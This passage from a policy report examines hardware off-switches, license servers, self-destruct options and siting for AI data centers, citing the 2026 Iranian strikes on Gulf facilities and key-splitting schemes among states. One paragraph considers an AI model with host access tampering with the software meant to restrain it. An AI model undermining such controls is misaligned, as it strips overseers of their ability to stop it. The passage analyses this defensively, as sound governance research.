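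An off-switch need not give the authority access to private data, so it avoids one major objection to Clipper, but the problem of trust remains. Petrie and Aarne worry that a state could hide a backdoor in FlexHEG and use it to sabotage AI chips, either by stopping them or by introducing errors that are hard to trace. They propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that outsiders could inspect it, whereas Clipper's encryption was secret, which gave outsiders little reason to trust it.

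Customers could also avoid the Clipper chip by using other encryption products. Buyers of advanced AI chips have few alternatives today, so governments could impose an off-switch more easily. But foreign buyers who distrusted the switch would have a stronger reason to develop their own chips.

### License servers and AI-assisted attacks

By 2026, the most capable AI models could find and exploit software flaws with little human help. A license server would be an attractive target for anyone using such a model, because a single break-in could unlock chips in many countries. Ma and colleagues cite measurements showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since mid-2024. If progress continues at close to that pace, a licensing system designed today will face much stronger attackers by the time most frontier chips use it.

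Keeping the signing key off the internet would help, but computers would still have to use it, because a site with a billion security blocks may need a billion signatures a day. An attacker might therefore trick those computers into approving licenses for the wrong chips without stealing the key. As a safeguard, people could approve a daily limit for each site, and an isolated signing machine would enforce it. A break-in elsewhere in the system could still disrupt license deliveries, but it could not create licenses beyond the limit.

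The threat could also come from inside the data center. Ma and colleagues consider whether an AI model with broad access to its host computer could alter the software meant to restrain it. In Petrie's 2025 design, that software only carries random numbers and licenses to and from the security blocks, which check every signature themselves. A model that took control of the software could not forge a license. It could block genuine ones, but then the chips it was running on would stop.

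## Could data centers be built to be destroyed before they are captured?

With enough time and good laboratories, an invader might unlock chips that an off-switch has disabled. One proposed remedy is to build the means of destruction into a large cluster, so that the owner can make it permanently useless before a captor can run it. The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy briefly mentions such mechanisms as an extra safeguard alongside remote shutdown. Scher and colleagues also raise the option of destroying existing chips, but as something governments could do in peacetime instead of monitoring the chips under a treaty.

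Engineers have published very little on how to build a whole data center that could be destroyed before capture. The closest research concerns single chips and small enclosures. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes responses to tampering that range from deleting secrets to permanent self-destruction. It lists building these responses into AI chips affordably and in large numbers as an unsolved problem, partly because the enclosure has to let heat and very fast data connections through.

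Petrie and Aarne note that the protected enclosure could be as large as an entire data center. Larger enclosures are probably quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around a particular chip, but they make a false trigger more expensive. At $31,000 per chip, a false trigger costs the owner $31,000 if each chip has its own mechanism, $2.2 million if a rack of 72 chips shares one, and $3.1 billion if 100,000 chips do.

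### What the owner could destroy

The table below applies to a captured cluster of 100,000 H100s. The training times are based on the same speed as the license example in the previous section, and the other delays are rough judgments.

| What the owner destroys | Time needed | Delay to the captor | Loss to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys that decrypt the model weights | Moments | Time to train a replacement: 6 days for a model like GPT-4, over 9 months for a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run | Very little if a backup exists elsewhere |
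| Keys that the chips need to start | Moments | Until the captor finds the keys or a way around them | Use of the chips, permanently if no backup exists |
| The chips themselves | Moments, if the mechanism works | Until the captor obtains new chips, possibly years | About $3.1 billion |
| Power and cooling equipment | Minutes to hours | Days to many months, or less if the captor moves the chips | Repairs and lost use |

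**Weights.** An owner that stores a model's weights encrypted can make them unreadable by deleting a key a few dozen bytes long, without overwriting terabytes of data. The copy in the chips' working memory disappears once the chips lose power. An owner with a backup in another country loses only the work done since the last backup. But erasing the weights leaves the captor with working chips and does not affect copies stolen earlier.

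Scher and Thiergart describe a related safeguard, in which only certain chips can decrypt a model. A captor who took the disks would need those chips as well. They doubt the safeguard would survive a physical attack on the chips unless manufacturers made them much harder to tamper with.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could respond to tampering by deleting the key it needs to start up. Petrie and Aarne identify a weakness in one version of this idea, where the deleted key protects firmware that every chip shares. A captor who obtained that firmware once could revive all the chips, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could supply it.

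Erasing a key is reversible only if another copy exists, so Petrie recommends backups of the keys that sign licenses. But a captor can try to steal or demand a backup that would let the owner revive the chips after recovering the site.

**Chips.** Destroying the chips delays the captor until it can replace them. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers sent servers equivalent to at most 16,000 H100s to China in a few weeks. A captor would need more than six deliveries of that size to replace 100,000 chips. A state with its own chip industry might replace them without smuggling. The benefit also has a time limit. Epoch AI research cited by Petrie and Aarne suggests that chips stop being useful for frontier AI development within about four years of the next generation's launch.

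**Power and cooling.** A crew might replace a cut cable in days, but replacing a large transformer built to order could take many months. The captor may not have to wait for repairs if it can move the chips. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s draws up to about 130 megawatts, so the captor could divide the chips among 13 buildings with 10 megawatts each. Scher and Thiergart describe two methods of emergency shutdown, cutting off the site's power and unplugging individual chips, and neither does any damage. Scher and Thiergart advise against housing AI chips with other important computing, which would also stop if the whole site lost power.

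An owner with good backups could therefore erase the weights at the first serious warning, since a mistake would do little harm. Deciding to destroy the chips would be much harder.

### Chipmaking machines in Taiwan

The nearest industrial precedent involves the machines that make advanced chips. Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (May 2024) cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that both companies had ways to disable the most sophisticated machines. According to the full report, which TechCentral republished, ASML could remotely shut off its extreme-ultraviolet machines, which sell for more than €200 million each.

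US officials had privately raised the risk of an invasion with their Dutch and Taiwanese counterparts. ASML reassured the Dutch government that it could disable the machines remotely, and the Netherlands ran simulations of an invasion. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment, so the public evidence for the shutoff is secondhand.

The case resembles a foreign data center in that a supplier keeps some control over hardware that an invader might capture. But ASML's machines need such frequent upkeep that they soon stop working without its spare parts, so a captor would probably lose the use of them even if the remote shutoff failed. AI chips, by contrast, can run for years without the manufacturer's help. Some would break down, but the captor could keep the rest of the cluster running.

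Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force." He thought the factories would stop once they lost their real-time connections with the outside world, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*. An ordinary data center would lose customers if somebody cut its connections, but it could still train a model.

### The "Broken Nest" proposal

McKinney and Harris (2021) made a more drastic proposal in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal. They doubted that the United States could still stop China from conquering Taiwan, and thought that threatening a war between great powers was too dangerous. Instead, they wanted Taiwan and the United States to convince Beijing that a successful invasion would leave it worse off. They thought the most effective part of this plan would be a threat to destroy TSMC's plants. China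 made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, so losing TSMC's chips would stall its high-tech industries in the middle of a war.

McKinney and Harris acknowledge that China might not believe the threat. They suggest an automatic mechanism that would destroy the plants once an invasion was confirmed, together with a public commitment by Taiwan's leaders and plans to evacuate skilled workers. The mechanism would reduce the chance that leaders hesitate, but someone would still have to confirm the invasion, and a mistaken confirmation would destroy the plants in peacetime.

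They cite the precedent of Sweden, which threatened to wreck its own iron mines during the Second World War to deter a German attack. They also want the United States to reassure China that it does not support formal independence for Taiwan, which is a form of Pauly's coercive assurance.

Taiwanese officials rejected the idea. In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that Washington would consider evacuating TSMC's engineers if China attacked, and that some US officials favored warning Beijing that the United States would destroy the company's plants. Chung reports in *Taiwan denies US has plan to evacuate chip engineers* that Taiwan's defense minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, told legislators that "there is no such plot" and that the military had never war-gamed one. Taiwan News reported a similar denial from Chen Ming-tong, head of the National Security Bureau.

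According to Tom's Hardware, Chen also thought destruction was unnecessary. He said that capturing TSMC would not let China make chips, because the company cannot produce them without foreign equipment and components.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* makes the same point about American equipment and adds two objections. China wanted Taiwan long before Taiwan made chips, so losing the plants would not deter it. Talk of destroying them also helps Chinese propaganda. In early 2023, Chinese state media and the foreign minister accused Washington of having a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan," a message that could weaken the Taiwanese public's will to resist.

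These objections apply unevenly to data centers:

- **Destruction is unnecessary.** This is weaker for a data center, because withholding spare parts would not stop it quickly.
- **The invader wants something else.** This applies with full force if an army is invading for territory and the cluster merely happens to be there. Destroying the cluster would not deter the invasion, but it would still keep the compute from the invader.
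- **The host's public will resent the plan.** Resentment would probably be milder over one company's cluster than over the center of a national economy. It would grow if the country's hospitals, banks or ministries relied on the site.

A threat to destroy a data center is also easier to believe than a threat to destroy TSMC, because losing one cluster would damage the world economy far less.

### Nuclear weapons stored abroad

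The United States has stored nuclear weapons in allied countries since the 1950s, and it faced a similar problem because an ally's troops, a mutinous unit or an invader might take them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for nuclear weapons in NATO. These locks, now called permissive action links, prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code.

The US Defense Department's public handbook on nuclear weapons describes two further protections that some weapons have. One lets a crew disable essential parts nonviolently. The other detects a break-in and automatically damages critical parts.

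The danger of seizure by a host was more than theoretical. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkish authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base and arrested its Turkish commander. Analysts believed the United States kept several dozen nuclear bombs there. Control of the base would not by itself have given anyone the codes to the bombs.

Data center owners could copy this layered approach, starting with a lock and reserving permanent damage for a break-in. However, the comparison fails in daily use because a chip is worth buying only if it runs almost constantly, whereas a bomb can stay locked for its whole life. Technicians also have to repair a large cluster every day, which creates many more chances for a false trigger than guarding a small number of bombs in vaults does.

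The stakes are also lower for an AI chip than for a bomb. A government will readily sacrifice a usable bomb to keep it out of the wrong hands, because it could kill many thousands of people. A single chip is almost harmless, and its owner is usually a company that would expect compensation for losing it.

### Permanent destruction or a reversible shutdown?

Destruction has one clear advantage over an off-switch because the captor cannot undo it. In the previous section's example, 50 teams each unlocking one chip a day would give the captor about 18,000 working chips after a year, enough to repeat GPT-4's training in a month.

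The disadvantage is the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the owner of 100,000 chips receives a warning that soldiers are about to seize the site, and that keeping the cluster from them is worth $10 billion. If the warning is true, the owner will lose the chips whatever it does. If it is false, a two-week shutdown wastes about $24 million worth of chip time, whereas destruction wastes $3.1 billion. If *p* is the chance that the warning is true, the owner should act when

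*p* × $10 billion > (1 − *p*) × cost of a mistake.

A shutdown is justified once *p* exceeds about 0.2%, but destruction only once it exceeds about 24%. An owner would therefore wait for much better evidence before destroying the cluster, and a fast-moving army might arrive first.

A potential captor can foresee that hesitation. In the earlier model of deterrence, the threat of a shutdown deters a host from seizing the site when leaders are 80% likely to order it and it is 90% likely to work. A destruct mechanism that never failed would make up for only a small drop in leaders' willingness to order its use. It would deter equally well only if they were at least 72% likely to do so, and below 67% it would not deter the host at all.

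False alarms also make complying less valuable to the host. In the same model, seizing the site is worth 35.2 to the host and complying is worth 40. If a false alarm destroys the compute and the host loses the full 40, deterrence fails when the risk of a false alarm exceeds 12%, or 8% if the host also suffers the added loss of 20. If a wrongful shutdown is temporary and reduces the value of complying by a tenth, deterrence holds even if the host is certain to suffer one.

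An owner could combine the two methods by switching the chips off first and having them permanently damaged only if someone breaks into them. Nobody would then have to order the destruction, and the captor would have the last chance to avoid it. If the alarm proved false, the owner could switch the chips back on.

This arrangement depends on enclosures that a state may be able to defeat, and on sensors that can distinguish a break-in from a repair. It also gives no protection against an army that only wants to deprive its enemy of the cluster, since that army could trigger the mechanism by forcing the enclosures open.

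## How does a data center's location change who can seize or destroy it?

A government that controls the land around a data center can send in police and cut the power, no matter who owns the machines. Location also determines whose drones and missiles can reach the site. The table below compares four siting choices. "Cut off" means stopping the compute from outside the building, through the power supply, the network or an off-switch.

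| Where the compute is | Who can seize it | Who can inspect it | Who can cut it off | Who can strike it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the leading state | The leading state | The leading state, and any partners it admits | The leading state, and partners only if they hold off-switches | A major power willing to risk war with the leading state |
| Spread across partners | Each host, but only its own share | Each host, and other members by agreement | Each host for its own share, and holders of off-switches for all of it | The same powers, but they would have to attack several countries |
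| In a few monitored sites | The hosts, each with a large share | Resident international inspectors | The hosts and the joint body | Members under an agreed procedure, or an outsider with few targets to hit |
| On the soil of a less secure ally | The host or an invader | The host and the foreign operator | The host, and the operator if the chips have an off-switch | Any regional enemy with drones or missiles |

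Keeping all the compute in the leading state protects it best against foreign seizure but least against defection by that state. If that state is the United States, its government could take over a cluster within hours, and its partners could respond only from outside. Forethought lists threats those partners might make if Washington pursued AGI alone, such as withholding lithography machines, supplying China instead or, in the extreme case, striking the data centers. Withholding machines would slow the building of the next cluster but would not stop the existing one.

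Forethought would put half of a joint project's data centers in the United States, partly to win American consent and partly because electricity there is generally cheaper and easier to expand. The rest would go to the other founding members, provisionally Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If the project had a million H100s running at the speed in the earlier license example, together they could complete a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in 29 days. The United States, with half the chips, would need 58 days, while a partner with an equal share of the other half would need 15 months. Spreading the sites therefore restrains the smaller partners much more than the strongest one. To restrain the United States, the project would rely on its off-switches and encrypted weights. Unlocking the weights would require the consent of two-thirds of the founding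 members.

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would concentrate the compute in a few sites, making it easier to inspect but also easier to destroy. If an attacker has an 80% chance of disabling each site, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of disabling both of two sites but about a 1% chance of disabling all of 20. The odds are the same whether the attacker is a member bombing the sites as a last resort or an outsider trying to wreck the project.

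Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that a host government may have legal powers to make a company disclose data or change its operations, without seizing anything. The host also gains leverage during a dispute, because moving a large data center is slow and expensive. A friendly host could promise not to use either power, but a less secure ally also exposes the data center to missile attacks from third countries, a risk the owner cannot negotiate away.

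### The argument for remote sites

A strike on a data center in a city would kill nearby residents as well as staff, and leaders who foresee those deaths may never order it. The threat is more credible against an isolated cluster because fewer people would die. In the earlier model, raising the chance that leaders act from 70% to 80% was enough to make deterrence work, and building the cluster far from homes could plausibly raise it that much.

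Remote sites suit training better than inference. Brookings notes that inference works best close to users, because distance delays each answer, while the location of training matters far less. If banks and hospitals did their computing elsewhere, a strike on the training site would not cut off their service.

But a remote site also makes an attack easier for a rival that never joined the agreement, since it too would kill fewer people and might expect milder retaliation. Air defenses would help keep the rival out, but they would also obstruct partners trying to enforce the agreement militarily. An off-switch is more selective because only those who hold its keys can use it. Remote siting therefore most benefits states that can't use an off-switch, including the ones the owner has most reason to fear.

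Distance from homes is also little help if the site is close to a military target. The first part of the Gulf's largest AI project is under construction near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The base hosts US troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war that began in February 2026.

### The US-backed projects in the Gulf

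Emirati leaders unveiled that project, the UAE-US AI Campus, during President Trump's visit in May 2025. They planned 5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity on one site of about 26 square kilometers. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the developer is closely tied to the state that could seize the site.

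The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster that will cost $30 billion. Its first 200 MW were due to start in 2026. At the power use assumed earlier, that could power about 200,000 H100s, which could repeat GPT-4's training in three days. Mehr News Agency's *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, an Iranian account of the Gulf's AI projects, reports that Nvidia supplies the processors and that OpenAI is to be the main operator. But The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease more than six months into the war.

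In Saudi Arabia, the main developer is Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia are its partners. Here too, the government that could order a seizure already owns the local company.

Washington's conditions on the chips mostly concern China. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centers built by Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. G42 and Humain also had to phase out Huawei equipment and divest from Chinese technology platforms, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026). In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved selling each company the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. These terms reduce the risk that chips or data leak to China, but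 they would not physically stop the host country from taking over a data center.

The sources who described the UAE's plans to Reuters discussed air defenses, but not who would guard the chips inside. Emirati forces control the roads and the airspace regardless of who employs the guards. If G42 does, it could lock out American staff without a confrontation. If an American company does, the Emirati government would have to seize the site openly, which would at least give the owner a clear signal to use an off-switch.

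Seizing a data center would still hurt a government that depends on American chips. Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran* reports that Natasha Ahmed of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, argues that Washington's influence over the supply of advanced chips makes it hard for Gulf states to reduce their dependence. The United States could also freeze the UAE's investments in American data centers, which makes them resemble Schelling's hostages. These ties give the UAE good reasons not to seize the campus, but they do not deter Iran from attacking it.

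### The first strikes, March 2026

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed this and described structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting. A satellite image of one UAE site taken two days later showed a damaged roof, but SynMax's *Ground Truth* (2026) rejected claims that the building had burned to the ground.

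Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility and said it had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the US military. Amazon holds US military contracts, but that does not show that these buildings did military work. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, describes the attack on the UAE sites as very likely deliberate, but calls it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they ran American or Israeli military programs. According to a statement in the Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers*, moving certain US military data to the Gulf would have required special authorization, and it was unclear whether anyone had granted it.

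Responsible Statecraft blames Washington for mixing civilian and military computing. Its evidence is that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, during the campaign, and that Claude runs on Amazon's cloud. But that cloud has sites in dozens of regions worldwide, so Claude may not have run in the Gulf.

### Target lists and strikes on Iranian data centers

On 11 March, a news outlet affiliated with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) published a list of 29 "tech targets" in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. The list included six IBM sites, five each for Amazon and Microsoft, four for Google, and three each for Palantir, Nvidia and Oracle, according to *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Asia Society reports that the IRGC threatened 18 technology companies, including Apple and Meta, on 31 March.

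Iran's armed forces followed in April with a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. The video included a map with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map showed the correct location, which had not been public.

Iran's own data centers also came under attack. On the day Iran published the 29 targets, a strike hit a Tehran data center linked to Bank Sepah that held salary records for the IRGC and the army. CSIS reports that the strike disrupted their pay but does not name the attacker. According to Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus*, the nonprofit Holistic Resilience attributes strikes on at least two Tehran data centers to the United States and Israel. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* that the United States attacked one Iranian data center in response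 to Iran's strikes. These accounts make it likely that US or Israeli forces hit Iranian data centers, but they don't establish which country struck which site.

### The strikes in April and July

Bahrain's interior ministry said on 1 April that crews were fighting a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack. It did not name the company, but a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). The next day, the IRGC claimed to have struck both Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data center in Dubai (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). The Modern War Institute at West Point later described the Oracle site as damaged.

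The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June to end the war, but they were exchanging fire again by July. On 21 July, the IRGC said several cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026) reported in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* that nobody could independently verify the claim at the time.

Later evidence confirmed damage but not the claim of total destruction. ICT Business reports that Armed Conflict Location and Event Data, a nonprofit that tracks conflicts, recorded strikes on a site in Askar on 18 and 21 July and on another in Zallaq on 24 July. OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* reports that Bloomberg reviewed European satellite images showing damage at both sites. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure*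 notes that AWS's status page recorded no new disruption after the 21 July claim. But the Bahrain region was already offline, so another strike would have had few services left to interrupt.

Iran attacked Bahrain again in mid-November after a lull of several months. The IRGC said it had aimed its drones at a US air defense radar rather than a data center, according to The National's *Iran attacks Bahrain in 'blatant challenge' to peace push* (2026). The two sides had still not reached a peace deal, so the data centers remained at risk.

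### Damage, recovery and lost data

Careem, the region's largest taxi and delivery platform, restored its services within 48 hours, according to *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026). Customers of Emirates NBD and the Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank had intermittent trouble with mobile and phone banking. The UAE generally has strict rules on where domestic companies keep data, but it let some organizations move theirs abroad.

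The data centers themselves took far longer to recover. The Wall Street Journal reports that AWS had restored only five services in each country more than six months after the first strikes. More than 130 services were still disrupted in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain.

On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of its three UAE zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The company was working to restore the other two UAE zones and expected to tell Bahrain customers more in early 2027 (BolNews, *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE*).

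Amazon divides each region into at least three separate zones, all within 100 kilometers of one another, so that one can take over if another fails, but it had not prepared for a bombing campaign. The strikes damaged several sites at once, which defeated the usual backup arrangements, as Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Copies on other continents worked better. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* argues that the cloud companies' worldwide redundancy makes their services behave like a military network built to survive attack.

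AI training benefits less from that redundancy. A developer can keep a copy of its model weights on another continent, but it can resume training only if it has enough free chips there. Brookings notes that an attacker doesn't have to hit the chips if it can damage their power or cooling equipment. If an attack stopped a cluster of 100,000 H100s for six months without damaging the chips, the owner would lose about $310 million worth of chip time, at the $1.7 million a day estimated earlier.

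Iran's strikes did not test whether a data center built to withstand them would survive, because AWS's guards, fences and cameras were meant to stop intruders. As far as public evidence shows, Iran also did not hit a large AI training cluster. The Wall Street Journal expects such clusters to be easier targets because they are much larger than the cloud facilities Iran struck.

### Insurance and the new UAE plan

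Data center insurance has become much more expensive, and some insurers won't cover certain risks. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh told Goldman that even companies that can get coverage will still bear some of the risk themselves. The Wall Street Journal puts the cost of each gigawatt of AI capacity at $50 billion or more. CSIS suggests that the US government could act as a backup insurer if private policies don't cover acts of war. It also wants Washington to declare that it will treat an attack on critical US companies' assets as an attack on the United States. Either policy would make American taxpayers or soldiers bear part of the risk of a company's choice of site.

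The UAE is reconsidering its plan for a single campus. Reuters' sources expect the first phase to go ahead with extra protection and the rest to become a network of sites around the country. Officials are considering drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and blast-resistant concrete. They may also build some facilities underground and put the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. G42 says work is progressing as planned. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents the same Reuters report as an Iranian victory, which overstates a redesign that is still under review.

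Dispersal would protect the compute from an Iranian strike much better than from seizure by the host government. If the UAE divided the remaining 4 GW equally among 20 sites, one successful strike would stop only a twentieth of it. But each site could still power about 200,000 H100s, enough to complete a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run in under five months, and all 20 would still be under the same government. Inspectors would also have to visit 20 sites instead of one.

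Putting chips inside a mountain has a similar drawback. If the host seized them, the United States would find it harder to destroy them from the air and would depend more on an off-switch. Brookings also doubts that a hardened data center can reliably withstand sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones or protect its outside power supply.

### Did the attacks deter AI development?

Iran threatened companies for supporting US military operations, not for training advanced AI. No company could have satisfied Iran by limiting its models, so the attacks did not test whether threats can enforce such a limit. RUSI interprets the Iranian strikes partly as an attempt to restore Iran's deterrence by making the war more damaging to the United States and its Gulf allies. The Iranian strikes did not prevent further US attacks in July. Strikes on Iranian data centers also failed to protect those in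 the Gulf, which Iran attacked again in April and July.

Some investors probably hesitated. Doug Madory, an internet analyst at Infoblox, compared data centers to ships in the Strait of Hormuz, where attacks on two ships scare off the others. OpenAI's unsigned lease may be an example, but The Wall Street Journal does not establish why the deal stalled.

Microsoft, however, continued building a 200-megawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, and Microsoft and Amazon both still planned to open data centers in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026. On 2 November, OpenAI announced a partnership with G42 and ADNOC, the UAE's state oil company, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). The agreement is for using OpenAI's models in the oil business, so it shows continued interest in the UAE but not a decision to put more chips there.

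Tiền Phong reports that higher insurance and security costs in the Gulf might lead some companies to consider Singapore or India instead. A developer that moved its cluster would lose time and perhaps pay more for power, but it could still train the same model. To stop the training, Iran would have had to threaten the replacement sites too, including those in the United States.

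## Who should control an off-switch, and would states accept it?

An off-switch can stop chips in any country, so a state that accepts one on its territory depends on whoever holds the keys. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to set its rules. An owner with sole control could ignore any agreement, and if a foreign government had it, that government could stop the chips over a dispute unrelated to diversion. Two proposals would instead divide the power among several states.

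### The "Intelsat for AGI" plan

Forethought's plan would allocate votes by equity, of which the United States would hold 52%. The other eight founding members would share 15%, or less than 2% each. The plan reserves 10% for countries that have neither trained frontier models without permission nor attacked members. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%, but companies' shares would not carry votes.

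A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including deploying a model, releasing its weights and enforcing the project's agreements, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the nine founding members.

Everyone else together would hold at most 48% of the votes, so the United States could veto any major decision, including one to enforce the rules against itself. If companies bought all 23% of the shares on offer and nobody voted those shares, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. It would then need only the consent of five other founders.

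The off-switch is meant mainly to restrain the United States, which it could not do if using it depended on such a vote. Forethought would therefore give the leaders of every founding member access to the switches, but the text does not specify whether one leader could act alone. If one leader could, New Zealand could halt the project despite holding less than 2% of the votes, and so could anyone who stole its codes. If several leaders had to agree, the switches would restrain the United States only as far as those leaders were willing to confront it.

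The plan would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. The United States would need five partners to unlock a stored model, and any four founders could block decryption. But encryption can't replace the off-switches, because chips need decrypted weights to run a model. Once six founders had agreed to run one in an American data center, a government that took over the cluster while it was running might be able to copy the weights from it.

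Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for" shared switches. It suggests a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. In the previous section's example of a million H100s, half of them American, the other founders would have to destroy about $15.5 billion worth of chips to delay a 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP run by only about a month.

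Forethought presents the plan as work in progress. Its author has since become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all.

### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy addresses a different danger, which is that powerful states will protect a reckless project by refusing to act against it. If a member broke the rules, the international body that runs the shared sites could cut that member's access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute in general. Harsher steps would need more votes.

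The member states would also hold a collective off-switch that works independently of the body. About 30% of them could trigger it, though this figure is illustrative and the strategy allows for a threshold above 50%. A low threshold would prevent any coalition from shielding a dangerous project just by declining to act. It would also give small members real influence, while still preventing a handful of states from abusing the switch. A large enough minority could also force a pause in AI development against the body's wishes.

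The body would begin with a strong executive, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbors created in the early 1950s to pool industries they had recently used to fight one another. A parliament could dismiss the executive. As trust grew, states would regain control of more of the compute used for inference.

The low threshold makes it hard to restart the compute after a shutdown. If the same 30% of members can trigger the switch again at once, the compute runs only while more than 70% allow it. Three of nine members, or nine of 30, could then hold up permitted work to win trade concessions. Each shutdown could be made to expire after a few weeks unless a majority renewed it. This would limit such obstruction, but a dangerous project could wait out the shutdown.

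### How to split a key

For the weights, Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It lets any *k* of *n* holders recover a key, while *k* − 1 holders learn nothing about it. Here is a small example with nine holders, any three of whom can act:

1. The key is a number, such as 5.
2. A computer picks two more numbers at random, such as 2 and 3, and forms the curve *f*(*x*) = 5 + 2*x* + 3*x*<sup>2</sup>.
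3. Each holder receives one point on the curve. The first gets *f*(1) = 10, the second *f*(2) = 21, the third *f*(3) = 38, and so on up to *f*(9).
4. Any three points determine the curve, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key. The first three holders can calculate it as 3 × 10 − 3 × 21 + 38 = 5.

Two holders cannot work out the key, because every possible key fits some curve through their two points. A higher threshold needs a curve with more random numbers in it. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which partial knowledge gives no clue to the size of the key.

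The method has a drawback for off-switches, because whoever combines the shares sees the whole key and can afterwards act alone. That may be tolerable for a key that unlocks one model, but less so for a licensing authority, which signs constantly. Petrie notes that his off-switch design could instead require approval from several independent parties. Each would sign separately, and the chip would count the signatures. Belfield describes a similar rule for large training runs, which could begin only after all the parties had signed. A third method, the threshold signature, combines partial signatures into one without anyone assembling the key.

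These methods differ when membership changes. If manufacturers build nine public keys permanently into a chip, a state that leaves the agreement keeps its vote for the life of the chip. With a threshold signature, the remaining members can divide the same key into new shares, and the former member's share becomes useless if enough of the others destroy their old ones.

The number of signatures required also depends on the type of off-switch. Suppose any three of nine holders can stop the chips. If the chips stop on command, three holders must sign the command. If the chips run on expiring licenses, holders stop them by refusing to sign, so seven must sign every renewal. Equipment failures at three holders could then stop the chips by accident. If each holder independently had a 2% chance of being unreachable on a renewal date, the chance of at least one failed monthly renewal in a year would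 be about 0.7%.

Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, the lowest of his four grades, because nobody has built a prototype. Engineers still have to decide how to manage the keys and what a chip should do when a signer doesn't respond, and governments must choose the signers. Proposals to share the power to disable chips exist only in outline.

Auditing the signers would be hard too. Petrie and Aarne point out that anyone can prove an update was signed by showing the signature, but proving that nobody secretly signed one would probably require evidence from every device that contains the private key. They suggest requiring a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjustments within an agreed range. They also note that an update could change how chips accept future updates, so a majority might use one update to lower the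 threshold for the next.

### How many of nine holders should it take?

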